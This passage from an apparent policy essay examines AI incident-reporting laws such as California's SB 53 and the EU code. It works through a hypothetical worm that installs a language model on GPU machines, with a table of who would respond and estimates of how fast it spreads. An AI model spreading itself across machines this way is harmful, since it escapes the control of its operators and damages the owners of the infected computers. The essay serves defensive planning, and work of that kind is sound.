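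New York and Illinois use the same definition, so all three states would probably have missed the incident. The European code seems to fit the incident better, because its five-day rule covers serious security breaches even if no one is injured. OpenAI has signed the code, though it isn't obvious how the rule applies to a test of an unreleased model.

SB 53 has some useful features. Large developers must send Cal OES, the state's emergency office, summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, and its California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides a confidential channel for this. The law also lets members of the public submit reports. According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, reports are exempt from public records requests, but the state can pass them to the federal government. Arnold and Llerena would add reports on near misses, regular reports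 on unreleased models and the power to investigate. The power to investigate would have let the state ask OpenAI the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to ask.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the AI law it once fought (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting, mandatory outside testing, and state power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). None of these recommendations was law in early December.

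In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about flaws, threats and worrying abilities in their models. This could help one company recognise an attacker whom another has just banned, but the agreement gives governments and outside researchers no right to the information. In 2024 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ran two exercises with AI companies to rehearse an AI security incident, and used them to write the voluntary playbook it published in January 2025.

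### An AI worm found on a Friday

All these arrangements depend on a company running the model. They help much less when an attacker privately runs an open-weight model, so the following hypothetical case is a harder test.

Suppose a student runs a few honeypots (decoy computers) at home as a hobby. One Friday afternoon, the same intruder breaks into three of them, using a different route and different code each time. All three honeypots then start sending long questions to a computer with a powerful GPU at a small design company. The student suspects that a worm has installed a language model on that computer.

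| Step | Who would probably act | Authority | Where nobody has the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that it is a worm | The student, perhaps with friends | Anyone may study their own decoys, but entering the design company's computer could be a crime | Helping an amateur check the finding that evening |
| Raise the alarm | CISA, the CERT Coordination Center or the UK's National Cyber Security Centre | They accept voluntary reports | Deciding which of them leads across borders |
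| Look for a weakness in the worm | Security companies, AI companies, academics | None needed, since anyone can download the model | Making sure that somebody looks |
| Warn owners | CISA, ISACs, Shadowserver | CISA can give orders to civilian federal agencies; the rest is advice | Reaching owners who belong to no membership body |
| Cut infected machines off from GPUs | Cloud companies and internet providers | Their contracts with customers | Keeping one current list of addresses and getting every provider to use it |
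| Clean infected machines | Owners, or the FBI with a warrant | US rules let one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more court districts | Neglected machines, especially abroad |

Like Andy Sudduth in 1988, the student has to get a correct warning to people who will believe it. ISACs serve their members, and the student isn't one. California's form is open to the public, but an open-weight model small enough for one GPU would probably fall below the law's training threshold, and nobody has been hurt. The state evaluators know a lot about what models can do, but their job is to test models, and neither they nor the model's developer is required to help stop a worm.

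From the third step onwards, many capable people would probably offer to help. Security companies would want the publicity, and AI companies could use their best models to work on the captured code. Hugging Face reportedly used a Chinese open-weight model to end the July attack. This is a real improvement on 2017, but it still depends on somebody suitable taking an interest. If the developer is in China, as Z.ai is, a request for help might also have to pass between two governments, though China agreed quickly to help with Conficker.

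Companies that exchanged data over the weekend would want legal protection. If the Friday were 11 December 2026, the information-sharing law that provides this protection would expire that day unless Congress extended it again. The companies would probably share what they knew anyway, though some would consult their lawyers first.

Several federal bodies could lead the response. A 2016 presidential directive put the FBI in charge of investigating a major cyber incident and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims. The new White House task force on AI is a third candidate. None of them could switch the worm off. Even the shutdown power proposed in California would work only on a model that a company controls.

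How much the gaps matter depends on the worm's speed, and with a slow worm the lucky discovery matters much less than the organising that follows. At one doubling every three days, roughly what Anthropic's researchers expect of a worm on cheap devices, this worm would be only twice as large on Monday if the student had gone away for the weekend. If the defenders then needed three weeks to agree on a list of addresses and get providers to block them, it would grow another 128-fold, or seven doublings. The Conficker group took about ten weeks from the worm's appearance to reach its agreement in Atlanta.

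A worm that combined a language model with an exploit like EternalBlue would reverse this. If the number of infected machines doubled every half hour, it would grow from 1,000 to a million in about five hours, before most of the people in the table had read their email. Only an existing patch, a divided network or a mistake in the worm would help much on the Friday night.

### Coordinators, legal protection and rehearsals

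The list of addresses is the easiest gap to fill. Somebody has to be awake, know whom to call at each provider and check the list for errors. The Conficker group's members recommended two or three paid staff for this kind of work. The same staff could have taken the student's call, asked a security company to confirm the finding, and found out by Saturday whether anyone was analysing the model. They would not need to be better at reverse engineering than the volunteers.

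Legal protection would help most at the first step. A student who fears prosecution may say nothing, or may look into the design company's computer and then be afraid to explain how they found the evidence. American prosecutors have a policy against charging good-faith research, but it fits this case poorly, and the reform planned in Britain would not cover the case at all. For closed models, employees need protection most, because an employee who sees managers hiding an incident is the nearest equivalent to an outsider with a sample. SB 53 already protects whistleblowers.

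Many people who have fought worms distrust permanent bodies, and SB 53 is a good example in their favor. California wrote its definition of a reportable incident in 2025, and the definition, which two other states had also adopted, failed to cover a serious incident the following summer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the general difficulty that governments risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act early, but leave people exposed if they wait. The report defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules. That is reasonable, but the law doesn't collect much of that evidence if it produces no report about an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

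An official body might also discourage amateurs. If people believe that an AI emergency centre is watching, fewer may run honeypots at home, and the centre will miss whatever its designers did not think of. Nobody has measured this effect. Shadowserver offers some reassurance, because it has become a large permanent organisation without displacing independent researchers.

The objection is strongest against bodies that decide in advance what counts as an emergency or how to respond to it, and much weaker against a small staff that maintains a list of contacts and can change it when the threat changes. The important contacts were domain registries for Conficker and GitHub for the package worms, and they would be cloud companies for a worm that needs GPUs. The CERT Coordination Center has operated in roughly this way since 1988 and has adapted to every kind of worm described here, though it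 stopped none of them alone.

Rehearsals are the best protection against an outdated contact list or plan. Hospitals did not know whom to call during WannaCry because nobody had rehearsed the plan with them. CISA's 2024 exercises were a good start, but the agency may have lost many of the contacts in its staff cuts. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. A useful first exercise, which would cost almost nothing, could be to telephone the emergency contact at each of those companies on a Saturday night and record who answers.
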